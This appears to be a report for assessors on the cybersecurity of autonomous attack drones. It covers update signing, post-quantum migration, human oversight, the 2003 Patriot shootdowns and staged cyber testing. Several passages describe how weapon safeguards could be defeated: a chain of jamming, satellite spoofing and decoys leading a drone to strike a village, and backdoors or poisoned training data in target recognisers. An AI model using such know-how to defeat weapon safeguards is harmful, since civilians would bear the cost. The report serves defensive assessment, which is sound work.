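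An enemy who captures a drone has unlimited time to study it. If every drone uses the same key to decrypt updates, an enemy who extracts that key can read later updates and find flaws in them. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage. Protecting the software matters because hardware is easier to copy. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia reverse-engineered the airframe and electronics of the Hornet, a one-way attack drone from a US-Ukrainian partnership, but did not gain the Hornet's combat advantage because that depends on proprietary software.

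### Patching too early or too late

A flaw in an autonomous weapon remains while the correction goes through the retesting that Directive 3000.09 requires. A phone maker, by contrast, can release a correction after brief tests and fix any new problem a week later.

The best delay depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an enemy has a 1% chance of exploiting the overflow in any week, and an untested update has a 10% chance of containing a serious new fault. Each week of testing halves that second risk. If both failures would do equal harm, the total risk after t weeks is roughly

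1% × t + 10% × 0.5ᵗ.

The risk is 10% with no testing, 4.5% after two weeks, about 4.3% after three and 4.6% after four, so about three weeks of testing is right. If the enemy already has a working attack and the weekly chance is 5%, the risk is 10% after one week and 12.5% after two, so the owner should release the update within the first week.

Real owners won't know these numbers precisely, but they can estimate whether an attack is likely within days or years. They can also keep the drones on the ground, switch off the flawed component, or update 20 drones first and watch them. An unused drone in a canister is in little danger from a flaw that an enemy can exploit only in flight. Releasing version 14 can increase the risk to drones still on version 13, because an enemy who compares the two files can see what the maker changed.

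### New recognisers and target libraries

A target library is a file that describes the kinds of object a weapon may attack. Adding "fuel truck" to it changes what the weapon will strike without changing any code. Retraining the recogniser can have the same effect, but the change is harder to see. Both kinds of update need signatures, version numbers and tests.

An update can improve a recogniser's average accuracy and still introduce a dangerous error. Suppose the new version makes 400 errors on 10,000 test images, down from 500, but labels 12 of 200 ambulance pictures "radar truck", up from 2. The assessor should compare the old and new versions for each type of object, especially those the drone must spare. The assessor should also retest the old threshold, since a score of 0.90 from one model may be weaker evidence than the same score from another.

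Software files that each work correctly can still fail when their versions don't match. For example, if label 7 means "bus" in the new recogniser and "radar truck" in the old target library, a drone that has received only half the update may attack buses. The maker can prevent this by signing a list of the exact files that belong together and having the drone check its files against the list before it starts.

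The manufacturer's engineers write a drone's flight code, while military staff may need to remove a target type from its target library quickly. Separate signing keys would let the drone accept a new library from those staff without allowing them, or someone who stole their key, to replace the flight code. The staff's key could also be limited to removing target types, so that adding one would require a second signature.

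### The attack on Russia's drone firmware service

In July 2025 a cyberattack hit the distribution system for "1001", modified firmware that adapts Chinese DJI drones for Russian forces. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the firmware removes the manufacturer's flight limits and improves resistance to GPS spoofing. Its developers, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers – To the Front, do not offer it for public download, and service centres install it from special laptops that receive updates from a remote server.

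The developers announced that unidentified hackers had breached the servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and disabled the system. They said that nobody had altered the firmware and that the risk of a backdoor was "extremely low", but told operators to disconnect the laptops.

Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, adds that the developers later checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. This check provides weak assurance if the intruders had access for more than a week. Its reliability also depends on what the developers compared the files with, because intruders who control a server may be able to change both the firmware and the reference copy stored beside it.

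Even without altered firmware, the attack could reduce the supply of usable drones. The developers claimed 200,000 converted drones by March 2025, and the service centres claimed 250,000 by the end of May. Shakirov estimates from these claims that a shutdown would delay 500 to 560 conversions a day. The analyst Samuel Bendett questioned an earlier total and called such figures impossible to verify. Shakirov finds them plausible because they amount to one or two drones a day at each of more than 400 centres.

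Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote. He considered Ukrainian intelligence a reasonable guess, partly because of a February 2024 attack on COS Project, another Russian group that modifies drone software. Ukraine's military intelligence and the volunteer IT Army of Ukraine both claimed the February attack. Kyiv Post, apparently describing the same operation, reported that Russian forces had lost access to their drones. Shakirov reports only that users could not update their controllers, a much smaller effect.

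The attack on "1001" is a reason to cut off the update service as well during the example drone's month-long test without outside services. Crews should be able to reinstall approved software from an offline copy and check its fingerprint against a record kept somewhere else.

### Code planted in captured drones

Capturing a drone can also be risky for the captor. In 2025 reports spread that Ukraine had put malicious code in its drones to harm Russians who recovered and reused them. The claims came largely from Russian sources and social media. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua quotes the social media user GrandpaRoy2 and the Telegram channel of a Russian project that trains drone operators. The project said its operators had found several infected drones at the front, and that one kind of code burned out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone.

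Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of an article in Forbes magazine, traces the evidence to a video and a Reddit post. The post also described code that blocked the installation of new firmware, and code that hijacked a reused drone and revealed its operator's location. Птушкина (2025), in *Украинские беспилотники заражают российские системы вредоносным ПО*, a Russian-language account of the same article, reports that the damage is fairly small because it mainly affects the drone or the connected computer, not a whole network.

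These sources do not establish how common the code is, or whether some of the "viruses" were ordinary protections such as secure boot, which would also reject a captor's firmware. Crews can take precautions with little effort in any case. They should examine captured drones only on computers that never connect to their own weapons or ground stations, and should treat any of their own drones that has been out of their control as captured.

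### Why the mathematics behind signatures may weaken

A signature is secure only while nobody can work out the signing key from the public key. RSA, a widely used method, shows why. Take the public numbers 33 and 3, the secret number 7 and a file whose fingerprint is 4. The maker signs by raising 4 to the power 7 and keeping the remainder after division by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The drone checks the signature by raising 16 to the power 3:

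16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the fingerprint.

Anyone who notices that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find the secret, which is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Real keys replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long. People trust RSA because decades of attempts to factor such numbers quickly have failed, although no one has proved it impossible.

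NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could undermine widely used public-key methods, and that longer RSA keys are not a solution. Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that experts believe even quantum computers can't solve quickly.

New mathematics could weaken a method sooner. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. These weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the affected methods or say whether they are used for signatures, encryption or both. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US post-quantum standards were unaffected.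 Even so, they moved the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Others disagree about how alarmed to be. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve methods were affected. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes the security executive Keenan Skelly, who insisted two days before the companies' statement that "nobody broke RSA". But Skelly also singled out devices whose cryptography was set at the factory, because owners would have to replace the devices themselves. Prince's assumption is safer for a weapon that may stay in service for decades.

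### The NSA's rules for signing firmware

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged owners and makers of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) lists weapon systems among these national security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly.

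The main deadlines were set before the warning. New national security systems must use the approved methods from 1 January 2027, unless the rules make an exception. Owners must phase out equipment that cannot support these methods by the end of 2030, and the methods become mandatory a year later. Firmware has an earlier target. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the NSA's instruction to begin the transition immediately and use only the approved methods for signing by 2030. The NSA gives firmware priority because devices often can't change how they check it, so the method is "locked in for the life of a system".

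The agency approves three signature methods for firmware. ML-DSA is suitable for any kind of signature. LMS and XMSS are only for signing software and firmware, and their security depends on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for a long time.

LMS and XMSS build on a simple kind of one-time signature. For each binary digit of a file's fingerprint, the maker creates two secret numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the fingerprints of both. To sign the file, the maker reveals the secret that matches each digit. The drone can check these secrets against the published values, but an enemy can't work out the secrets that remain hidden. LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this scheme and combine many one-time keys under a single public key.

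Signing two different files with the same one-time key reveals extra secrets, which can help an enemy forge a third signature. This could happen accidentally if the maker restores an old backup that doesn't record which keys have since been used. The NSA therefore recommends keeping that record in the signing hardware and requires that backups not allow keys to be reused. The assessor should ask the maker to demonstrate a recovery from backup.

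A separate result, published days before the joint statement, gives another reason to consider LMS or XMSS for a check that nobody can change later. In it, Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto reports that the method does not break the standard in practice, but that the company is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

### What a weapon with a fixed signature check can do

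Suppose the first program the example drone runs can check only RSA signatures, and nobody can rewrite it. If someone finds an attack that can forge those signatures, the drone will still start its installed software, detect accidental damage to files and reject forgeries by anyone who lacks the attack. An enemy who has the attack must also get a forged file into the drone through a laptop, a network or physical access.

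The maker can add a post-quantum check to the later software, but the drone must then require both signatures for ordinary updates. If it accepts either one, an enemy only has to forge the weaker one, and the new check adds nothing. Stern makes a similar point about networks. If 99% of devices have moved to post-quantum encryption, about 98% of the connections between devices are secure (0.99 × 0.99), but an intruder can still pose as any device that has not moved and deceive the rest of the network.

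The added check cannot repair the root of trust. Someone who can forge an RSA signature and write to the drone's memory can replace the boot loader and all the newer checks. Some chips have room for spare public keys, which lets an owner cancel a stolen key, but a spare RSA key has the same mathematical weakness. The only full repair is new hardware. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

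A buyer can avoid most of this if the contract requires a post-quantum root of trust, plus spare memory and processing power. An ML-DSA signature at the level the NSA requires is 4,627 bytes, compared with 256 for a common size of RSA, so a small chip may not have room for it.

The owner of drones already in storage can restrict who handles them and check their memory before use. Altered software could report false memory contents, so the crew would need equipment that reads the memory chip directly. They would then compare the result with an approved fingerprint, which doesn't depend on RSA. At ten minutes per drone, checking 500 would take about 83 hours, and the crew would have to repeat the check on any drone that later left their control.

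## How weaknesses combine when human oversight is reduced

A forged update, a false position or a deceptively painted truck does harm only if every later safeguard fails to stop it, and on most weapons the last safeguard is a person. An assessor needs to know what that person contributes to security before accepting a weapon that operates without a person in that role.

### What a person does for security

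An operator can notice that something looks wrong. In April 1999 an American F-15E launched a video-guided bomb at coordinates where headquarters believed there was a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, uses this incident to show what a human operator adds to a weapon. The officer's check of the video would have helped just as much if an enemy had planted the coordinates.

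People can also use knowledge that the machine lacks. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The system had misclassified sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

A person can also refuse an order. Scharre points out that soldiers who heard a radio order to "attack friendly forces" might easily dismiss it as a ruse, whereas a weapon would carry out the order if the message passed its checks. Approving attacks one by one also slows the pace, so an error is not immediately repeated across many attacks. And someone who learns that one drone has hit a bus can ground the rest of the fleet.

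The table shows how much of this remains as supervision decreases.

| What a person does | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices oddities | Before each attack, if the video is clear | Only if watching at the right moment | After the strike, from whatever evidence remains |
| Brings outside knowledge | Before each attack | If there is time to send an abort order | Only before launch |
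| Refuses | By doing nothing | Only by acting in time | Only by not launching |
| Slows the pace | At every attack | No | Only by spacing out the launches |
| Stops the rest of the fleet | By withholding further approvals | As fast as the link allows | Only weapons still on the ground |

Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop means that the weapon no longer needs approval to attack, and the operator has to intervene to stop it. If the operator is distracted or confused, or their link is jammed, the attack therefore goes ahead, when before it would have been prevented.

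Distance also makes a weapon harder to stop. A ship's crew can cut the power to a gun that malfunctions, but a remote supervisor has to rely on software. Scharre warns that one intrusion could both cause wrongful attacks and stop operators from regaining control.

### One chain of attacks on the example drone

Suppose the designers of the example drone chose the most dangerous lost-link behaviour, so that it continues its attack when contact ends. An enemy could then combine three attacks:

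1. Jamming cuts the link. The crew loses the video and can no longer send an abort order.
2. False satellite signals slowly shift the drone's estimated position until a village outside the permitted area appears to be inside it.
3. A dummy radar truck stands in the village, and the recogniser returns "radar truck, 0.93".

Every condition in the flight code is now met, including the absence of an abort order, so the drone dives.

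Each attack would do less harm alone, because in combination each one removes a safeguard against the others. If the enemy only jammed the link, the drone would still search the right area. If the enemy only gave the drone a false position, the operator might see that the river was on the wrong side of the village. If the enemy only placed a dummy inside the real permitted area, the drone would waste a munition, but planners would have chosen that area because it held few civilians.

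Testing weaknesses separately can hide the danger of their combination. Testers who measure how often operators spot a false position will probably do so with a working video link, so their result does not show how often operators would spot one when the link is jammed. Jamming and spoofing also tend to occur together, because the same enemy units often do both.

A rule that the drone may attack only with current permission would help most, because it breaks the chain at the start even if the drone never detects the false position or the dummy. Map matching might expose the false position, and better training data might expose the dummy, but both require the drone to recognise a deception.

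### How much protection an operator adds

Suppose a deception passes the sensor checks one time in ten and fools the operator one time in five. If the two fail independently, it succeeds in

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

of attempts. Without the operator, it succeeds in 10%. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 33% to 88%.

The assumption of independence matters more than the exact numbers. The general formula is

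chance of success = chance of fooling the sensors × chance of fooling the operator once the sensors have been fooled.

A good decoy breaks the assumption because it can deceive both the sensors and the operator. If a dummy truck passes the sensors 10% of the time and fools the operator in four of every five of those cases, its chance of success is 8%, and removing the operator raises it only to 10%. If a computed pattern on a truck passes the sensors equally often but fools a person only once in 100 times, removing the operator raises its chance of success from 0.1% to 10%.

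To measure how often operators miss the recogniser's mistakes, a manufacturer needs to test them on images that have already fooled the recogniser, not on randomly chosen ones. The recogniser's box and label should be on the screen, since they may influence the operator. Images that fool the recogniser are scarce, so the estimate will be imprecise. If 20 of 200 attempted deceptions fool the recogniser and four of those also fool the operator, the true rate for operators could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

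### One flaw in 50 weapons

Now suppose that each of 50 drones has a 2% chance of failing dangerously on a mission. The expected number of failures is

50 × 0.02 = 1,

whatever the cause. But the cause makes a great difference to the worst outcome.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 36% | 98% |
| Chance that six or more fail | About 0.05% | 2% |
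| Chance that all 50 fail | Practically zero | 2% |

Independent faults might come from worn connectors, while a shared flaw might be a bad update or a backdoor in the recogniser. The fleet with the shared flaw will usually look better in trials, because nothing goes wrong in 98 trials out of 100. Real fleets have both kinds of fault. If half of each drone's 2% risk comes from a shared cause, the whole fleet still has about a 1% chance of being lost at once.

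The calculation also covers only failures that happen by chance. An enemy who has found the flaw can trigger it deliberately, and will probably wait for the day when it does the most damage.

Human error is less uniform. Scharre writes that people in the same situation may reach very different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This argument is sound for people who judge independently, but weaker for crews who have had the same training and see the same display.

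Vignard's 2017 paper warned that shared flaws may stay hidden for longer as operators step back. Vignard adds that this change may also leave people unable to act as a "redundant safety feature". The weapon would then lose a human backup when hidden flaws make one more important.

Vignard also points out that learned systems sometimes solve problems in unexpected ways, so operators who are used to such surprises are less likely to recognize odd behavior as a possible sign of an attack. Vignard adds that when a weapon stays out of contact for a long time, an enemy has longer to find a flaw, and the owner may be unable to patch or recall the weapon.

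Hijacking one drone could take hundreds out of service. Vignard expects that if an intruder turned one autonomous weapon on civilians or its own side, the owner might ground the whole class during the investigation.

### Harm before anyone stops the weapons

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do after a failure before a person can correct it. This depends on the warhead and the surroundings, the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's reach and the time until someone intervenes. For a fleet, the main relationship is

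wrongful attacks before a stop = rate of attacks × delay before the stop,

up to the number of weapons available.

In an example with 50 drones, a shared flaw makes one drone attack the wrong object every two minutes. If supervisors stop the drones after four minutes, there will be two wrongful attacks. If the drones have no data link and the crew first hears of the attacks after an hour, there will have been 30 by then. After 100 minutes, all 50 drones will have been used.

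Scharre illustrates the effect of time and reach with two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. The same targeting error is more dangerous in the Harpy because it has over 30 times as long to come across something it should not hit. One Harpy can make only one wrongful attack, but a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of them.

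The delay includes the time people need to understand what is happening. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced some 2,000 alarms. They took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A manufacturer that promises human supervision should therefore report how long supervisors took to stop an unannounced simulated failure.

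A low error rate can also make a weapon seem safer than it is. Scharre notes that a weapon with a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces each time it encounters them could still hit them hundreds of times over millions of encounters.

Scharre compares autonomous weapons with versions that keep a person in the loop, and he assumes that this person is paying attention. He gives no way to measure how likely a failure is, and he advises scepticism about anyone's estimate. But his argument about consequences does not depend on such an estimate, because a weapon that nobody can stop will do more harm when it fails than one that a person can stop, however rare failures are.

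### The case for removing the operator

People have performed poorly at some of the tasks that autonomous systems would take over. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted. People made most of those mistakes. In 1988 the overloaded crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thinks that better automation might have prevented the shootdown.

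People also tire, particularly when nothing happens for long periods. A US Army general described the job of an air defence crew as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Crews may also be too slow. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a human crew.

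The operator is also a target, and in Ukraine drone pilots have become prime targets. An enemy can deceive, bribe or kill the crew, break into the ground station, or attack the link between the crew and the weapon. Removing the link eliminates attacks on it.

The American weapon LOCAAS shows that the dilemma is old. Developers designed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Defence leaders worried that it might hit the wrong things, especially on long searches over large areas. Work explains that a data link could have let operators intervene, but it would have raised the cost and added vulnerabilities.

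Scharre replies that cutting the link blocks only one route for an attack. Malware can still enter during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and without the link the owner cannot regain control. He expects cutting the link to reduce the chance of an intrusion somewhat but to increase the possible harm by more.

In the earlier example, a takeover causes two wrongful attacks with a link and 30 without one, so cutting the link reduces the expected harm only if it makes a takeover more than 15 times less likely. Cutting a poorly protected link may meet that condition. Cutting the link may also reduce the expected harm if an intruder who controls it can block the order to stop, since the link then does nothing to limit the harm.

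As a middle course, designers can give the drone a link that can only reduce its authority, by cancelling an attack, shrinking the permitted area or removing a target type. An enemy who took over this link could ground the fleet but not direct its attacks. If the drone also lost its permission when it received no signal, designers would need a separate way to renew that permission and would have to protect it more strictly than the link.

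### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system is a test case for both arguments. It can wait for approval before each launch, or fire automatically unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the first loss occurred at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, as a British Tornado returned to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had apparently failed without the crew's knowledge. Scharre writes that the Patriot was waiting for human approval to fire, which its operator gave.

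The operator had little chance to draw on outside knowledge. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the crew was newly trained and that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. It describes the battery as working in "autonomous mode", which here evidently means cut off from others, not firing by itself. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. According to FlightGlobal, the British inquiry counted those rules among the key factors in the accident, along with training and the software's criteria for classifying targets.

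In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Army psychologist Hawley (2007) blames the failure of the human check on automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what a machine reports. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never covered this. Investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In terms of the earlier formula, a crew that accepts whatever the software reports is certain to be fooled whenever the software is, so it adds no protection.

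After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the next accident. On 2 April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and one fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, probably because its seeker found the aircraft while searching for the missile.

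These errors were rare compared with the number of aircraft flying. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas. The two shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. When real targets are scarce and harmless objects are common, even a small error rate can mean that a large share of attacks are mistakes. The example drone would face the same problem if it searched an area with two radar trucks and thousands of other vehicles.

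The incidents support the sceptics on individual attacks, because people approved or enabled both mistakes, but Scharre on the fleet as a whole. After the second loss, the Air Force barred the Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, and they fired no more missiles during the campaign. Patriots that nobody could stop might have met the same conditions again. Soon after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

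That stop still came ten days after the first error. Patriot shot down only one more aircraft in that time because it fired so rarely, but a fleet of loitering munitions could use up all its weapons in ten days. No enemy deliberately caused either shootdown. However, the false missile track shows that stray signals alone can create a target, so a deliberate deception might do so too.

Experts disagreed about the remedy. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that recommended running the system manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. Hawley is less hopeful, writing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that even well-trained people are bad at staying alert and knowing when to step in. The Army has since taught crews to question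 the system's classifications, but he still considers their training too short.

Hawley's evidence justifies relying on an operator only for the protection that realistic trials have demonstrated. It is a weaker argument for removing the operator altogether, because a person can ground a fleet without having to judge a blurred image in three seconds.

### Autonomy in use in 2026

Until recently, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only in the final stage of an attack, when a drone locks on to a target that a pilot has already chosen. Both are now testing drones that choose targets themselves.

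Kramer (2026) describes a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July in the *New York Times* report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators had programmed a small Russian Molniya drone to fly to a particular gas station. Ukrainian officers and experts said that once there, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall first and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

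Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the same report, lists the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers inside. Ukrainian experts said the code showed which types of object the drone had been trained to attack.

The account relies heavily on officials from Ukraine, a party to the war. Reporters photographed computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A drone could use a camera and a computer only for navigation, so the most important evidence is the code, which outsiders have not seen.

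The strike shows autonomy in use, and neither report suggests that anyone tampered with the drone. People had selected the gas station, so the strike doesn't show that a machine chose a civilian site by mistake. Under the American definition, as Work explains it, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a person has selected the specific group of targets, which might be a cluster of tanks. For security, the missing antenna matters more than the label, because nobody could call off the drone if someone drove up to the pumps.

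Some of the drones failed to explode, and the computer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, so investigators could read its target types and the terrain images it used for navigation. An enemy with that information would know much better how to deceive the next drone, and without a link, operators could not update a drone already in flight.

Ukraine is testing similar systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said. By late August, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

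### Limits that work without an operator

If nobody can intervene during a mission, designers and planners have to limit the possible harm in advance. Existing work describes how the US military has restricted autonomous weapons to a library of target types, a search area and a search time. CAPTOR, a naval mine from 1979, shows that such limits can work well in a suitable environment. It sat in deep water and released a torpedo at submarines but not at surface ships. There were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

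A smaller area contains fewer things to hit by mistake. Suppose eight decoys or harmless look-alikes stand evenly spaced in a square 10 kilometres wide, and each has a 10% chance of fooling the example drone. The chance that at least one fools it is 57%. A square 5 kilometres wide contains two of them, and the chance falls to 19%.

Time limits also reduce the drone's exposure, but if the satellite receiver supplies both the position and the clock, one false signal could defeat the area limit and the time limit together. A simple timer that starts at launch avoids this. A small battery is better still, because no update or radio message can increase its capacity. Designers should likewise store the maximum area and duration where an ordinary mission file cannot change them.

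The number of attacks is easiest to limit when each weapon can strike only once, because the crew can then cap it by launching a few drones at a time. If the crew sends five and waits for evidence of what they hit before sending five more, a shared flaw causes at most five wrongful attacks before someone has a chance to notice. This restores some human control without a data link, but only if the crew has another way to see the results.

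Mixing software versions reduces the chance of losing a whole fleet at once. Suppose 25 drones run one version and 25 run another, and each version has an independent 2% chance of a fatal flaw. Compared with running one version on all 50, the expected number of drones lost is still one, but the chance of losing all 50 drops from 2% to 0.04%. However, the chance of losing at least half the fleet rises from 2% to about 4%. Mixing therefore helps an owner who can withstand the loss of 25 drones but not 50.

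The versions also have to be different enough that they don't share the same flaws. Two recognisers trained on the same poisoned images may share a backdoor, and two programs may contain the same faulty library. Separate teams and separate training data give more protection than a second version made by the same team from the same data. Vignard notes that using different code has drawbacks, because systems from different suppliers may interact in unexpected ways and are expensive to test together.

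Staggered updates apply the same idea over time. An owner of 50 drones might update ten, fly some of them without warheads for a week, and then continue with the next ten. An obvious fault in the new file then affects ten drones instead of 50. A backdoor that waits for a trigger would still go unnoticed in all five batches, and an urgent correction would take four weeks to reach the last one. The owner can shorten the intervals for such a correction, but should keep one approved batch on the old version until the new version has flown, unless attackers are already exploiting the old flaw.

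## Testing the whole weapon and deciding whether to field it

Built-in limits, mixed software versions and staggered updates reduce the harm a failure can do, but an owner can find out whether they work against an enemy only by running test attacks on the finished weapon. The Pentagon has published a procedure for these tests, and assessors in other countries can use most of it.

### The six phases of US cyber testing

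GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) lists six phases of cybersecurity testing from the Pentagon's 2020 guidebook. The first four take place during development and the last two during operational testing, when a trained unit uses the weapon in realistic conditions. The phases include cooperative tests, in which the weapon's engineers help testers look for flaws, and adversarial tests, in which a red team attacks the weapon.

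| Phase | What testers do | What it could mean for the example drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Read the security requirements and plan how to check them | Replace "resistant to jamming" with "withholds its attack within 30 seconds of losing contact" |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | Look for ways in and ask how each could affect the mission | Complete the table of inputs and trace each one to the decision to strike |
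| 3. Cooperative search for vulnerabilities | Look for known flaws and choose repairs | Find that the ground station runs outdated software |
| 4. Adversarial test during development | Attack the weapon with an enemy's techniques in realistic surroundings | Try to make the drone choose a target outside the permitted area |
| 5. Cooperative assessment in operational testing | Search again in the setting where the weapon will work | Examine drones and laptops as a unit has set them up |
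| 6. Adversarial assessment | Attack a trained unit during a mission and record the effects | See whether the crew recognises a false position or blames a faulty receiver |

The requirements in Phase 1 determine what testers can prove in the later phases. They can test whether a drone meets a requirement to hold fire within 30 seconds, but not whether it meets a requirement to be "secure", because nobody can say what failure would look like.

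Phase 2 may include a tabletop exercise, in which operators, engineers and people playing the enemy talk through a mission. This costs little and can reveal problems that specialists might miss when working separately. For example, the radio engineer might mention that permissions to strike expire according to the satellite clock, and the navigation engineer might reply that an enemy can falsify that clock.

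Phases 4 and 6 both use a red team, but only phase 6 tests the weapon together with the people who will operate and defend it. A drone that passes phase 4 by sending a correct warning may fail phase 6 if the crew has learned to ignore that warning because it appears on every flight.

### The 2025 guidebook and the 2026 manual

The Pentagon issued a new guidebook for the development phases in June 2025. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a webinar by an official of the Pentagon's developmental test office, presents a cyber working group as crucial to the guidebook's approach. The group studies the threat, the attack surface and the functions essential to the mission, then decides what to test first.

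*Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (February 2026), a manual from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself), sets out mandatory procedures to go with this advice. It describes a cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting that testers repeat throughout a weapon's life. The manual does not replace operational testing, so phases 5 and 6 still have their own rules, including those in the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which absorbed older memoranda on cyber and radio-spectrum testing.

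Several provisions of the 2026 manual would help any assessor. Testers must be independent of the developers, and they may not drop a component from the test plan on the grounds that they know it will fail. Government staff must at least observe every cyber test the maker runs. For weapons with AI, the working group should consider poisoned training data, tampering with the model's parameters and theft of the model. Contracts should give the government access to the maker's laboratories and specify who repairs the flaws if the government rejects the weapon.

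The manual also tells programme managers to budget for disposable or restorable equipment, because some tests destroy what they test. Destructive tests are easier to arrange for a $5,000 drone than for a bomber, so the maker of a cheap munition has little excuse for testing only in simulation.

### Why tests of single attacks are not enough

Suppose testers want to know how the example drone copes with jamming, false satellite signals and a dummy truck. Each attack can be present or absent, which gives

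2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

Three attack methods give eight possible test conditions. Testing with no attack and with each attack alone covers four of them, but leaves out the three pairs and the combination of all three. An enemy with all three methods would probably use them together. Even if 20 flights in each of the four tested conditions produce no wrongful decision to strike, testers can't infer from them how the weapon would behave in the other four, because each safeguard that worked may have depended on another that was still intact.

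Twenty flights in each of the eight conditions make 160 flights. The drones can fly without warheads and, instead of diving, report a decision to strike, so testers can reuse them.

Three attacks are manageable, but the table of inputs at the beginning has 12 rows, which make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. An assessor has to choose among them, and can do so using the table's last column, which lists who or what would notice a false input. For each input, testers attack both the input and whatever is supposed to notice the attack. A comparison with the inertial unit should expose a false satellite position, so testers combine false satellite signals with a badly calibrated inertial unit. A second person should catch a wrong mission file, so they also give that person a false copy of the order. The choice should also reflect what one enemy could do at one time. A unit at the front can easily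 jam a link and spoof a position, but it is unlikely to have poisoned the training data unless its government prepared the attack years earlier.

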